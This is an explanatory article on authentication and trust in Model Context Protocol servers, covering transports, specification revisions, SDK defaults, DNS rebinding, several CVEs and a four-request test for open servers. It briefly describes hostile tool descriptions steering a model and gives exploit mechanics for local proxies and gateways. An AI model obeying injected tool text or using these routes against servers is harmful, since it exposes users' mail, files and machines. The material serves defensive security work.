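# Authentication and Trust in Model Context Protocol Servers, Local and Remote

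## What an MCP server is and what its users have to trust

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to reach tools and data in other programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in November 2024. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs another program to look up a customer record, save a file or send a message. An MCP server is one such program. The protocol defines the messages an AI application exchanges with a server to discover and use what it offers, so a developer can write a server once and connect it to any application that supports MCP. Many MCP servers are small programs running on a user's own laptop, while others are services on the internet.

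When the protocol's maintainers announced its July 2026 revision, they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of their main software development kits, the libraries developers use to build servers and the applications that connect to them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The TypeScript and Python kits had each passed one billion downloads in total. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures don't show how many servers exist or how many people use them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that Claude's directory listed over 950 servers and that millions of people used them every day.

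### One tool call from request to result

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The host creates a client for each server it connects to, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The server offers tools, which are functions the model can call, and may also offer data to read and ready-made prompts. The host keeps the full conversation, and a server receives only what its client sends.

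Take a server that sends mail, and a user who types into the AI application: "Tell Dana the meeting has moved to Thursday." By this point the client has usually sent the server a `tools/list` request, and the server has returned a tool definition for everything it can do. For the mail server there might be just one:

```json
{
  "name": "send_mail",
  "description": "Send an e-mail from the user's account",
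  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The host collects the definitions from all its servers and gives them to the model, as Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes. The model never contacts the mail server. It produces a structured request that names `send_mail` and fills in the three fields, and the client turns this into a `tools/call` message (shown here without the version and client details that accompany every request):

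```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_mail",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "dana@example.com",
      "subject": "Meeting moved",
      "body": "We now meet on Thursday."
    }
  }
}
```

The server's code then sends the message to a mail provider and returns a result, perhaps the text "Message sent". The client passes that text to the host, which adds it to the conversation, and the model generates a reply saying that Dana has been informed.

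A person does not always review a tool call before it is sent. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that defines these messages, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Some products skip this step. In Claude's Research feature, for example, the model can call tools without further approval, according to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*.

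In this exchange, the model reads two pieces of text that come from whoever wrote the server: the tool definition and the result. Padilla (2026) points out in *Exposed by Design* that models take in tool descriptions as trusted context before they compose the arguments of a call, so a hostile description can steer what the model does next. The protocol also has no way to check a result such as "Message sent" against what happened. A server that sent the mail and also forwarded a copy to a stranger could return the same words.

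### A child process or a network service

The messages mean the same thing however they travel, but there are two standard ways to carry them, which the specification calls transports.

In the stdio transport, the client starts the server as a child process on the same machine. According to Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the client writes one message per line to the server's standard input and reads the replies from its standard output. The connection needs no network address. When the client closes the input stream, the server should exit.

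To set this up, a user adds a few lines to the AI application's configuration file. For the mail server they might look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "example-mail-server"],
      "env": { "MAIL_API_KEY": "..." }
    }
  }
}
```

The package name is invented, and nobody should run it, because anyone could publish a package under that name. `npx` is a package runner that downloads a package if needed and runs it. The package comes from npm, a public registry of software packages. For Python, the equivalent runner is `uvx` and the equivalent registry is PyPI. The `-y` flag approves the installation in advance, and the `env` block gives the server a key for the mail provider. Model Context Protocol's guide to local servers uses the same pattern for a server that manages files. The entry doesn't specify a version, so it doesn't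 determine which code will run.

The other transport, Streamable HTTP, is for servers that are already running somewhere. In Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) the server is an independent process that can serve many clients at a single web address, and every message reaches it as its own HTTP request. The same mail server, offered this way, takes up even less of the configuration file:

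```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "mail": {
      "type": "http",
      "url": "https://mail.example.com/mcp"
    }
  }
}
```

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses this format and treats an entry without a `type` as a stdio server. In Claude's other applications, the user pastes the address into a settings form. The connection then starts from Anthropic's cloud, even when the application runs on the user's computer, so the server has to accept traffic from the public internet. A server behind a company VPN will not connect unless its operator lets Anthropic's addresses through the firewall. An operator who makes a server available to these applications therefore loses at least some of the protection of the private network. Anthropic has a research preview of tunnels that avoid this exposure.

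People who test servers will encounter two versions of the HTTP transport. Under the November 2025 revision, a client opened a session with an `initialize` message and then repeated a session identifier on every request (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July 2026 revision dropped both, and a tool call is now a single self-contained request. The session identifier was never meant to prove identity, and Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from using sessions for authentication.

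Local servers usually use stdio, but a developer can also run an HTTP server on a laptop, where other programs on that laptop and, in some cases, websites can reach it. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious site points its own domain name at the visitor's machine, and the browser delivers the site's requests to the local server. The specification therefore requires HTTP servers to check the header that names the website a request came from, and recommends that local servers listen only on the machine's internal address.

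### Whose rights the server uses

A local server runs with the rights of the person who started the AI application. According to the guide to local servers, it runs "with your user account permissions" and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The mail server needs only a network connection and one key, but its process can also read the user's documents, the private keys in the home directory and the configuration file that holds the keys for every other server. The separation between servers that the architecture promises applies only to MCP messages, so a local server can still open another program's files unless somebody has sandboxed it.

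A remote server runs on its operator's machine and has access to accounts, but it cannot read the user's disk. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that many such servers both check the AI application's credentials and present their own to the service behind them. What the mail server can do depends largely on whose credentials it presents. If each user signs in, the server can act only on that user's mailbox. If the operator has stored one company-wide key, anyone who can call `send_mail` can send mail with the company's authority. Anthropic gives organisations the same warning about connectors with a shared key, and advises them to choose a key limited to what all members should be able to reach.

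### Who is calling?

The operator of a server needs to establish who is making each request, which is called authentication, and decide what that caller may do, which is called authorization. For example, a server that sends email might authenticate Ana from customer support, then authorize her to send from the support address but not from the director's. Over HTTP, the client usually sends an access token with each request, a credential showing that the caller has been granted access. A server must accept only tokens issued for it, because otherwise a token stolen from an unrelated service would also give access to that server.

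MCP requests normally include the client's name and version, but these don't prove the client's identity. The fields exist for debugging and compatibility, and the client fills them in itself, so anyone can write "Claude Desktop" there.

The operator's question hardly arises over stdio, because the only program at the other end of the pipe is the client that started the server. Zhou and colleagues therefore place both inside one trust boundary. Over HTTP, any program that can reach the address can send a well-formed `tools/call`. The specification makes authorization optional, and Padilla lists several popular hosting platforms, including Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces, that give each new service a public address and enforce no authentication of their own. A mail server hosted this way will send mail for anyone unless the developer adds a check.

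### Whose code is running, or whose server is answering?

With the `npx` configuration, the user has to worry about code instead. Running `example-mail-server` means trusting the people who wrote it and anyone else who can publish a new version under its name. It also means trusting the people who wrote its dependencies, the other packages it needs, which the package runner downloads along with it. Red Hat asks both developers and users to verify the integrity of every dependency, which is a lot of work for a user who only wants to send email. Provenance, the record of where a package came from, can solve part of this problem. A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced the package. It can tie the package to a particular code repository, but someone else has to judge whether the code there deserves trust.

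With the remote address, the user has no package to inspect. HTTPS confirms that the connection goes to `mail.example.com`, but not who owns that domain or what their software does with the mail. The name a server reports for itself does not help, because the specification does not guarantee that it is unique. The label in the application can also mislead. If a custom connector's address is on a domain that matches an entry in Claude's directory, the application displays the listed service's name and branding, even though an organisation's administrator may have added the connector and its staff may have built the server. The maintainers' guide, Model Context Protocol's *Connect to remote MCP Servers*, tells users to verify a server's authenticity before connecting, but offers no procedure beyond sticking to trusted sources. According to Anthropic, a server's developers can also change how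 its tools behave after the user has connected.

### Why one answer does not supply the other

Zhou and colleagues found a server that gave access to a company's customer database. The company had intended it for internal use and had forgotten to add authentication. Anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The server was what it appeared to be, so the company could not have learned from checking its publisher or source code history that strangers could use it.

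In the opposite case, `mail.example.com` has a proper sign-in page, issues short-lived access tokens and rejects every request without one, but its operator keeps a copy of everything users send. The authentication works as intended and protects the operator's service from strangers, but it does nothing to protect users from the operator. If anything, the sign-in page makes matters worse, because it looks reassuring and is where users grant access to their mailboxes. A malicious package started over stdio is an even clearer example, because only the user's own client can call it, yet its code can still read the user's files.

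The two configurations of the mail server could contain identical code. A developer might publish the package on npm with a valid provenance attestation, and a company might install it on a public machine and serve it over HTTP. The attestation is equally true in both places. Only one client can call `send_mail` on the laptop, but anyone can call it on the public machine unless the company adds an access check. That check would not help people who run the package through `npx` learn what the code does on their own machines.

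## Deciding whether a server needs authentication, and why the default is none

The MCP specification has never required servers to authenticate their callers. Whoever builds or runs a server decides whether it does, and if they make no decision, the server usually accepts any caller that can reach it.

### What five revisions require

The first revision of the MCP specification, in November 2024, had no rules on authentication. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024), authentication and authorization "are not currently part of the core MCP specification", and clients and servers MAY work out their own scheme. In documents of this kind, a capitalized MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks advice that a developer may depart from for a good reason, and MAY leaves a free choice.

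The March 2025 revision of the protocol, which introduced Streamable HTTP, also added an authorization framework (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The framework builds on OAuth 2.1, a standard in which a user signs in at an authorization server, which then issues an access token for a program to use. Authorization was "OPTIONAL" on the official page for that revision and still is in the 2026 text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. *Authorization* advises developers who support it to follow the framework over HTTP but not over stdio. A stdio server should take its credentials from the environment, as the mail server does with the key in its `env` block.

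The revisions in between changed the framework's contents but not its status. The March text showed a single program both issuing and checking tokens, and in June Model Context Protocol (2025) separated the two jobs. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), from November, recommended a new way for clients to identify themselves, while Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) specified how a server must answer a request from a forbidden website. Most of the authorization changes in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (July 2026) concern clients.

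| Revision | Authorization | New duties for servers | New duties for clients and authorization servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Not in the specification | None. Servers MAY agree a scheme with clients | None. Clients MAY agree a scheme with servers |
| 2025-03-26 | OPTIONAL | Protected servers MUST answer HTTP 401 when authorization is missing, and MUST validate tokens. All Streamable HTTP servers MUST validate the `Origin` header | Clients MUST send the token in a header with every request, never in the web address |
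| 2025-06-18 | OPTIONAL | Protected servers MUST publish which authorization server issues their tokens, and MUST reject tokens issued for another service | Clients MUST name the server for which they want a token |
| 2025-11-25 | OPTIONAL | All Streamable HTTP servers MUST answer an invalid `Origin` with HTTP 403 | Both SHOULD support Client ID Metadata Documents, which let a client identify itself by a web address |
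| 2026-07-28 | OPTIONAL | No new duty to check callers | Authorization servers SHOULD identify themselves in their responses. Clients MUST check that identity when present, and MUST NOT reuse credentials at a different authorization server |

The only duties in the table that apply to a server that accepts everyone are those about `Origin`, the header that names the website a request came from. The others apply once a developer decides to require a token. The November 2025 revision places these requirements after the words "When supported", but some accounts overlook this condition. Hyrax (2026), for example, wrote that the revision had already made OAuth 2.1 mandatory for HTTP servers, and the text does contain enough MUSTs to give that impression.

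Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* transport rules recommend "proper authentication for all connections", so an HTTP server without authentication departs from a recommendation but breaks no requirement. A fixed secret key in a header could satisfy this recommendation. Zuplo's *MCP authentication* describes such a key as outside the OAuth framework but not against it. It also reports that, of the methods it compares, only the framework's OAuth flow gets a server into the ChatGPT and Claude connector directories, which may give some developers a stronger reason to use OAuth than the specification does.

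New rules also take time to reach clients. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one. An operator who wants to rely on a recent rule should first check which revision the clients support.

### How servers end up open

Some operators open a server on purpose. Others end up with an open server for reasons that have little to do with one another.

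According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's designers initially had in mind a single AI application talking to a local process over stdio. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* likewise describes early users downloading servers and running them locally. Authentication would have added little to these local setups. But the first revision also had an HTTP transport, so for about four months developers could put servers on a network while the specification offered no standard way to protect them.

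The software development kits (SDKs) also start from no authentication. In the official Python SDK a developer turns it on by passing two arguments, as Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* for that SDK explains:

```python
# No caller check
mcp = MCPServer("Notes")

# Token required over HTTP
mcp = MCPServer("Notes", token_verifier=..., auth=...)
```

The program stops with an error before serving a request if it has only one of the two arguments, but it starts normally if it has neither. All the server examples in the SDK's deployment guide, Model Context Protocol's *Deploy & scale*, omit both, including one whose tool issues refunds. The guide covers other settings and notes at the end that a server with a real hostname also needs a token, but a developer who copies the refund example and stops reading there will have a server that doesn't require authentication.

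Hosting platforms like those Padilla lists give a server its public address. A Python developer who deploys to one will probably find at first that the server rejects every request with HTTP error 421, because by default the SDK accepts only requests addressed to localhost, the name a machine uses for itself. The developer fixes this by adding the public hostname to a list of allowed hosts. The server then accepts requests from anyone, because any caller can put that hostname in a request. This security setting guards against malicious web pages but doesn't identify callers.

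OAuth also takes work to implement. The Python SDK can check a token, refuse a request and direct the client to an authorization server. It doesn't supply a login page, a consent screen or a token, and the developer has to write the code that decides whether a token is valid. The official MCP tutorial has readers install Keycloak, a separate identity server, in a configuration they should never use in production. The 2026 authorization page lists ten standards and drafts as its basis, up from five in November 2025, although some of the additions are documents the earlier text already relied on. The preferred method of client registration has also changed, so some developers who implemented OAuth early will have to redo part of that work.

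Fixing one of these causes may not fix the others. A stricter SDK default would not shorten the OAuth work, and easier sign-in would not help a developer who doesn't realise that the platform has published the server.

### Should it stay optional?

The best argument for leaving authentication optional is that requiring it would be wrong for the large class of MCP servers that use stdio. A stdio connection is a private pipe between the client and a process it started itself. The connection has no header for a token, and making the client log in to that process would protect nothing.

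Public data is another good case for skipping authentication. If a server looks up weather forecasts that anyone can already read on a website, a sign-in page takes users' time and gives the operator accounts to look after. A protocol that required an identity provider before the first tool call would also lose many of the people who experiment with it, though I think this argument is weaker than it looks.

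Implementing full OAuth takes real work, but a server with a few known callers can check a secret in a few lines of code, if the clients can send one.

The argument against this default is that missing authentication is harder to notice than overly strict authentication. Users who are wrongly blocked complain within minutes, but when authentication is missing, legitimate users still get the right answers, so nobody has a reason to check. The company whose customer database Zhou and colleagues found had forgotten to add authentication. A default of none can therefore leave errors in place for months, and it leaves the work of adding authentication to the people least likely to know it is needed. Even a read-only tool can cause harm, because it may read private records or run up charges on the operator's account with another service.

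Both sides can be right. Servers that communicate over private pipes or serve public data can justifiably skip authentication, but that doesn't justify letting an HTTP server accept unauthenticated requests without warning because its developer left out two arguments. An operator who wants a public server could declare it public in one line.

### Why a web page can reach localhost

A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1, the machine's internal address, is unreachable from other machines, but the user's browser can connect to it. The browser runs on the same machine and runs scripts from every page the user opens. Many developers still treat a server on localhost as private.

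Browsers restrict those scripts through the same-origin policy, which normally lets a script read responses only from its own page's origin, meaning the same scheme, hostname and port. DNS rebinding defeats this by changing the address the hostname resolves to. Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* describes an attack in which the user opens a page on the attacker's domain, which at first resolves to a public address. The attacker then makes the domain resolve to 127.0.0.1. Because the script's next request goes to the same hostname, the browser permits it and lets the script read the reply, which now comes from the local server.

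The request still carries the attacker's domain in its `Host` header, which names the server the request is meant for. A local server can stop the attack by accepting only requests whose `Host` header contains a name such as `localhost`. Checking the `Origin` header helps in the same way, although browsers omit it from some same-origin requests.

The MCP Inspector, an official tool for testing servers, shows the risk of omitting these checks. It consists of a web interface and a proxy that relays messages to the server under test. The proxy can start stdio servers, so a request to it may include a command to run. Before version 0.14.1, the proxy did not authenticate requests. *CVE-2025-49596 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), identifies this as the cause.

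Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, showed that a web page could use the proxy to run commands on a developer's machine. The page could reach the proxy through DNS rebinding or by sending a request directly to 0.0.0.0, an address that Chromium and Firefox at the time still passed on to the local machine. The page's script did not need to read the reply, because the command ran as soon as the proxy received the request. Lumelsky also found Inspector instances exposed to the internet, which an attacker could exploit without a victim's browser. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity. GitLab's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025) credits Rémy Marot of the security company Tenable with reporting it.

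Version 0.14.1 added a session token and a check of allowed origins. The origin check stops hostile web pages, because their scripts cannot forge the headers it reads. It does little against other programs, which can send any headers they like, so the token is needed to stop them. Anyone running a local HTTP server faces the same two threats.

### Do the official SDKs check these headers by default?

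Most now do for servers on localhost, but only if the developer uses the standard way of creating one.

These advisories record the change: Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f* for Python, NVD's *CVE-2025-66414 Detail* for TypeScript, OSV's *CVE-2026-34742* (2026) for Go, Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* for Rust and DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026) for Ruby. For C#, documentation on GitHub leaves the setting to the developer.

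| SDK | Protection on localhost | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Python | On by default from 1.23.0 for servers made with `FastMCP()` | Servers built on the lower-level transport classes need explicit settings |
| TypeScript | Off by default before 1.24.0; `createMcpExpressApp()` now turns it on | Binding to all network interfaces does not turn it on |
| Go | On by default from 1.4.0 | Earlier versions leave it off |
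| Rust | From 1.4.0, accepts only local names in `Host` by default | Earlier versions have no `Host` check |
| Ruby | Fixed in 0.23.0 | Earlier versions have no check to switch on |
| C# | Not automatic | The developer must set `AllowedHosts`, because the underlying web server does not validate `Host` by default |

In the Ruby report's test, a server running version 0.18.0 received a request with a foreign `Host` and `Origin`, opened a session, and returned the secret text from a test tool. The test set the headers directly instead of running the attack through a browser, so it shows that the check is missing but not how often an attack would succeed. DevGuard estimates the chance of exploitation within thirty days at 0.19%.

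Model Context Protocol (2025) made the `Origin` check a MUST in March 2025. The TypeScript advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), dates from that December, and the Ruby advisory from July 2026. Official SDKs therefore went eight to sixteen months without enforcing a mandatory rule by default. Changing authentication from OPTIONAL to MUST would probably not get many open servers to require it either, unless the SDKs also changed.

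Compatibility is one reason such defaults persist. A code comment in Model Context Protocol's *transport_security* gives it as the reason the low-level Python check is off without explicit settings. For the same reason, the third-party library MCP Framework allows every origin unless the developer configures a list. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes a server that added a host check but still accepts all hosts by default, with a warning at startup.

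### Choosing by deployment

Whether a server needs authentication depends on what the least trusted caller who can reach it could do with its tools. This varies with the network and the credentials the server holds, so the same code can need different protection in different deployments.

Over stdio, the server doesn't need to authenticate its caller. The operator should still give it a key with only the permissions it needs, since the client will pass along whatever calls the model produces. A mail server that only drafts messages doesn't need a key that can send them.

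Running an HTTP server without authentication is harder to justify, even on the same machine. According to the Python and Go advisories, MCP's security guidance recommends against it. Any program on the machine can connect, including those run by other users of a shared computer. An open server is acceptable if it listens only on 127.0.0.1, validates the `Host` and `Origin` headers, and offers nothing that another local program shouldn't have. A server that looks up public documentation would meet these conditions, but the mail server would not, so its developer should either return to stdio or require a random token, as the Inspector now does.

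On an internal network, every employee, every contractor with access and any machine that an attacker has compromised can call the server. DNS rebinding also works against local network addresses, so an outside website can send requests through an employee's browser. A server without authentication is acceptable only when everyone on the network may use all of its tools and see all of its data, and when a firewall keeps everyone else out. A server that searches the staff handbook might meet that standard, but one that exposes customer records would not, even if the operator intends only one team to use it.

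The operator of a server on the public internet should assume that strangers will find its address and call every tool. The server can run without authentication if it returns only data the operator would publish on a web page, cannot change anything, and holds no credential that allows more than that. It also needs limits on how much each caller can request, because somebody pays for the computing. The mail server meets none of these conditions, except perhaps the request limits.

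### How a safe choice lapses

Suppose a developer builds the mail server for stdio and correctly leaves out authentication. A colleague wants to use it too, so the developer changes one argument to run it over HTTP, or puts a bridge in front that converts HTTP requests into stdio messages. The tools and the key stay the same, but the reason for leaving out authentication no longer holds, because the caller may not be the program that started the server. If the developer uses a bridge, the token check has to go there, because the Python SDK never runs its token verifier over stdio.

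Changing the address a server listens on can also invalidate the decision about whether it needs authentication. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from its own machine, while one that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts them through every network interface, including café Wi-Fi. Developers often make this change to get a server working inside a container. Model Context Protocol's *express* shows that, in the TypeScript SDK, the change also stops the `Host` and `Origin` checks from starting automatically. In Python, passing a public hostname as the `host` argument stops the localhost protection from starting rather than adding the hostname to the allowed list, so the server accepts every `Host` and `Origin`.

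Sometimes developers remove the safeguard because it gets in the way. Glama's *MCP 1.23.x DNS Rebinding Protection Fix* documents a project whose deployment on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, broke when the Python SDK began checking `Host`. The developers turned the check off, reasoning that their server communicated only with other servers, not with browsers. That may be sound for their cluster, but someone who runs the same code on a laptop, where the reasoning may not apply, has to turn the check back on.

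## Testing whether a server is open, and how many are

Reading a server's source code isn't enough to tell whether it is open, because changing one argument or putting a bridge in front of it can remove its protection. The operator has to send the running server requests it should refuse and check the responses. Researchers have run a simpler version of this test across the internet. Their headline figures for how many servers are open range from about 40% to 100%, mostly because they counted different things.

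### The test

The tester asks the server for its tool list four times, first with no credentials, then with an invented token, then with a valid token for another service, and finally with a valid token for this server. Testers should get the operator's permission before doing this to a server they don't operate.

Under the July 2026 revision each attempt is a single HTTP request, and Model Context Protocol's transport rules fix the headers it must carry. For the mail server, the first attempt looks like this in `curl`, a command-line program for sending web requests:

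```bash
curl -i -X POST https://mail.example.com/mcp \
  -H "Accept: application/json, text/event-stream" \
  -H "Mcp-Method: tools/list" \
  -H "Content-Type: application/json" \
  -H "MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28" \
  -d '{
    "jsonrpc": "2.0",
    "method": "tools/list",
    "id": 1,
    "params": {
      "_meta": {
        "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
        "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
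          "version": "1.0", "name": "auth-test"
        },
        "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28"
      }
    }
  }'
```

The `-i` option prints the reply's status code and headers. For the other attempts, the tester adds the line `-H "Authorization: Bearer TOKEN"`, replacing `TOKEN` with the token being tested. The Model Context Protocol's authorization rules specify the correct status codes.

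| Credentials sent | Correct response | What a wrong response means |
|---|---|---|
| None | 401 | A tool list means that anyone who can reach the address can read it |
| Invented token | 401 | A tool list means that the server looks for a token but doesn't check it |
| Valid token for another service | 401 | A tool list means that the server doesn't check for whom the token was issued |
| Valid token for this server | 200 and the tool list | A refusal means that the three earlier refusals may have had some other cause |

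A 401 to the first request is a normal part of signing in. As the Agentic AI Foundation explains, a client is supposed to start without a token, because it doesn't yet know where to get one. The server's reply should include a `WWW-Authenticate` header that points the client to the right authorization server. A server that checks a fixed key has no authorization server to point to, but it should still return a 401.

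The second request catches servers that accept any token. LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that connects applications to many model providers and, in some setups, to MCP tools, had this flaw until version 1.84.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, an attacker could reach the tools by sending a made-up `Authorization` header. LiteLLM tried to validate the header as one of its own keys. When that failed, a fallback meant for OAuth tokens gave the request an empty identity and let it through. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, the fallback did not distinguish a real token for another service from a worthless one. Shriki's *Off Guard* (2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz confirmed the flaw on hundreds of gateways on the internet. Because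 the attack required a header, an operator who tested only without credentials could have seen a correct 401 and missed the flaw.

The third request takes more preparation. Suppose a company uses one identity provider for its mail server and its room-booking app. The provider signs the tokens for both, so a mail server that checks only the signature and expiry date will accept a room-booking token. Anyone who steals one, or who runs the booking app and sees its users' tokens, could send mail as those users. To test for this, the operator signs in to the booking app with a test account, confirms that the token works there, and sends it to the mail server. The account should have few rights because the token may end up in the mail server's logs.

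A 403 in reply to this third request needs a closer look, because servers send 403 with the message `insufficient_scope` when they accept a token that lacks a required permission. A mail server that answers the booking token this way may not have checked which service the token was for, and a booking token with broader permissions might gain access.

The tester should also send requests from outside the office network, which may have access that strangers don't. The tester should try every address that leads to the server, because a gateway may check tokens at the public hostname while the machine behind it still accepts direct connections. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports an internet scan in which 61.5% of services answered at a bare IP address and the others responded only when the request named the right host.

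### Errors that are easy to mistake for a refusal

A server can reject a test request for reasons unrelated to the caller's identity. It must answer 400 if the protocol version in the header differs from the one in the body, or if it doesn't support that version. It must answer 404 if it doesn't implement the method, and a server that still uses the original HTTP transport may return 404 because it has nothing at that address. A 403 can come from the `Origin` check, and the Python SDK's 421 only means that the hostname isn't on the allowed list. An attacker can correct any of these mistakes, so a tester who gets one of these responses should fix the request and try again. If the fourth request, which carries a valid token, succeeds, the request is correctly formed.

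On servers that use the November 2025 revision, the tester has to open a session before requesting the tool list, and the Agentic AI Foundation gives the `curl` commands for this. A server may refuse the handshake, or accept it and refuse the list request. Both are acceptable, so a tester whose handshake succeeds still has to request the list. The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol already required a 401 for an invalid or expired token, so the expected responses are the same.

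If the server uses sessions, the tester also opens one with a valid token, then sends `tools/list` with the session identifier but no token. The March 2025 rules require the token in every request, even within a session, so the server should answer 401. If it returns the list, it accepts the session identifier as proof of identity. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* lists this among the flaws particular to such protocols.

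### An open list is not an open call

A server that returns its tool list to a stranger may still require a credential to call a tool. An operator might choose this arrangement so that people can see what a server offers before they sign in. With the mail server, strangers could see that a tool named `send_mail` exists and which fields it takes, but they could not send anything.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A server may hide a tool from some users but still let them call it, as PortSwigger warns. The mail server might leave `send_mail` out of the list for staff who may only read mail, but still send a message for any of them who includes the tool's name in a request. Hiding the name offers little protection because many developers choose the same names. Censys found 41 services with a tool named `run_command` and 39 with `execute_command`.

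So the operator has to repeat the test with a tool call. The `Mcp-Method` header becomes `tools/call`, and an `Mcp-Name` header repeats the tool's name. Calling a harmless tool is enough if the server checks tokens before it looks at the message. If each tool has its own check, the operator has to call the sensitive tools too. It is best to do this on a copy of the server connected to a dummy mailbox, with the operator's own address as the recipient. An error such as "mailbox unavailable" means the server failed the test, because the request reached the tool's code. If the server offers data to read, the operator also has to repeat the test with `resources/read`.

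Surveys of other people's servers usually list the tools without calling them, because a `tools/list` request changes nothing, while a `tools/call` request might delete a file or run up a bill. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how many servers list their tools without authentication than of how many allow those tools to be called without it.

### What the surveys counted

In July 2025 the security company Knostic published one of the early counts. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that Knostic's researchers ran more than 100 filters on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found 1,862 MCP servers. They checked 119 by hand with `tools/list`, and all 119 returned their tools. These results are very weak evidence of how common authentication was, because the search looked for servers that completed a handshake without credentials and would have left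 out any that refused.

Censys, which scans the internet continuously, built its own probe and began collecting data on 24 April 2026. Four days later it had found 12,520 services on 8,758 IP addresses, and by 6 May it had found more than 21,000 services. Much of that increase probably came from the new scanner finding servers that already existed. Censys counted only services that completed a handshake without credentials, so its total can't be used to work out what share of servers are open. Of the 12,520 services, 11,379 listed at least one tool and the other 1,141 advertised nothing. The total also can't be read as a number of organisations, because one IP address hosted 177 services, and 319 deployments with different local names shared an identical set of tools.

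Zhou and colleagues did measure a rate. They sent a handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses from Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, and kept the 7,973 that replied as MCP servers. Their script recorded which kind of authentication each server used. Two researchers then reviewed 100 of the 7,973 by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

Padilla searched more widely, in eleven sources that included package registries, MCP directories and public records of web certificates. Four runs in July 2026 confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla put 414 of them through a full set of security tests.

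| Survey | Servers counted | Finding | Does it give a rate of open servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg, July 2025 | 119 checked, from 1,862 found | All 119 listed their tools | No, the search excluded closed servers |
| Censys, April 2026 | 12,520 services | All answered without credentials | No, it counted only open services |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 validated, from 28,715 candidates | 40.55% open, 29.00% with a static token or key, 30.45% with OAuth | Yes, for servers in two search engines |
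| Padilla, July 2026 | 414 tested, from 640 confirmed | 91.8% without OAuth | Only in one run, where 106 of 464 were open |

The 119 servers in Goldberg's sample are unrelated to the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues later tested for sign-in flaws.

### Reconciling 91.8% with 40.55%

Padilla's 91.8% is the share of servers without OAuth (380 of 414). Padilla calls this the rate of "unauthenticated servers" in one passage, but a server without OAuth may still check a fixed token or key. The figures therefore don't show a jump from 40.55% to 91.8% in two months.

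For a fair comparison, we have to add the servers with static credentials to the open ones in Zhou and colleagues' data. That gives 3,233 + 2,312 = 5,545 servers without OAuth, or 69.55% of 7,973. Padilla also reports how many servers let a stranger call tools without a credential, but only for the third run.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.55%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
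| No credentials needed | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%) |

Sampling could explain all of the remaining gap of about 22 percentage points in the first row. Padilla confirmed a server only if it completed a handshake without credentials, and did not test servers that answered with an authentication error. An OAuth server that correctly rejects unauthenticated clients at the first message would therefore not be among the 414. Adding 132 such servers would give 380 of 546, or 69.6%, which matches the other study. There could have been that many, since Padilla's tests excluded 226 of the 640 confirmed servers, some because they rejected every probe and others because they were offline or sent malformed replies, and thousands of candidates never reached the confirmed list. But nobody has counted how many in either group used OAuth, so this shows only that the two results are compatible.

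In the second row the order is reversed, with Padilla's figure the lower one. The difference between listing and calling may partly explain this. Padilla counted servers that required no credential "on direct tool invocation", whereas Zhou and colleagues classified servers by their replies to a handshake. A server that answers any handshake but requires a key to run a tool could therefore count as open in Zhou and colleagues' study and protected in Padilla's. The two studies also drew on different sources, so the 22.8% shouldn't replace the 40.55% as the better estimate.

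The 40.55% figure could be too low or too high. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked 1,118 of the servers they had classed as OAuth, they found that 32 needed no authentication. Counting those 32 as open would raise the open share to 40.95%, and the 1,310 OAuth servers they didn't recheck might include more. But their script kept only servers that replied with a valid MCP message, so it may have missed protected servers that return a bare 401, which would make the open share too high. Duplicates could make the share too high or too low. Of the 1,118 servers, 387 were redundant, for instance because several addresses led to the same deployment.

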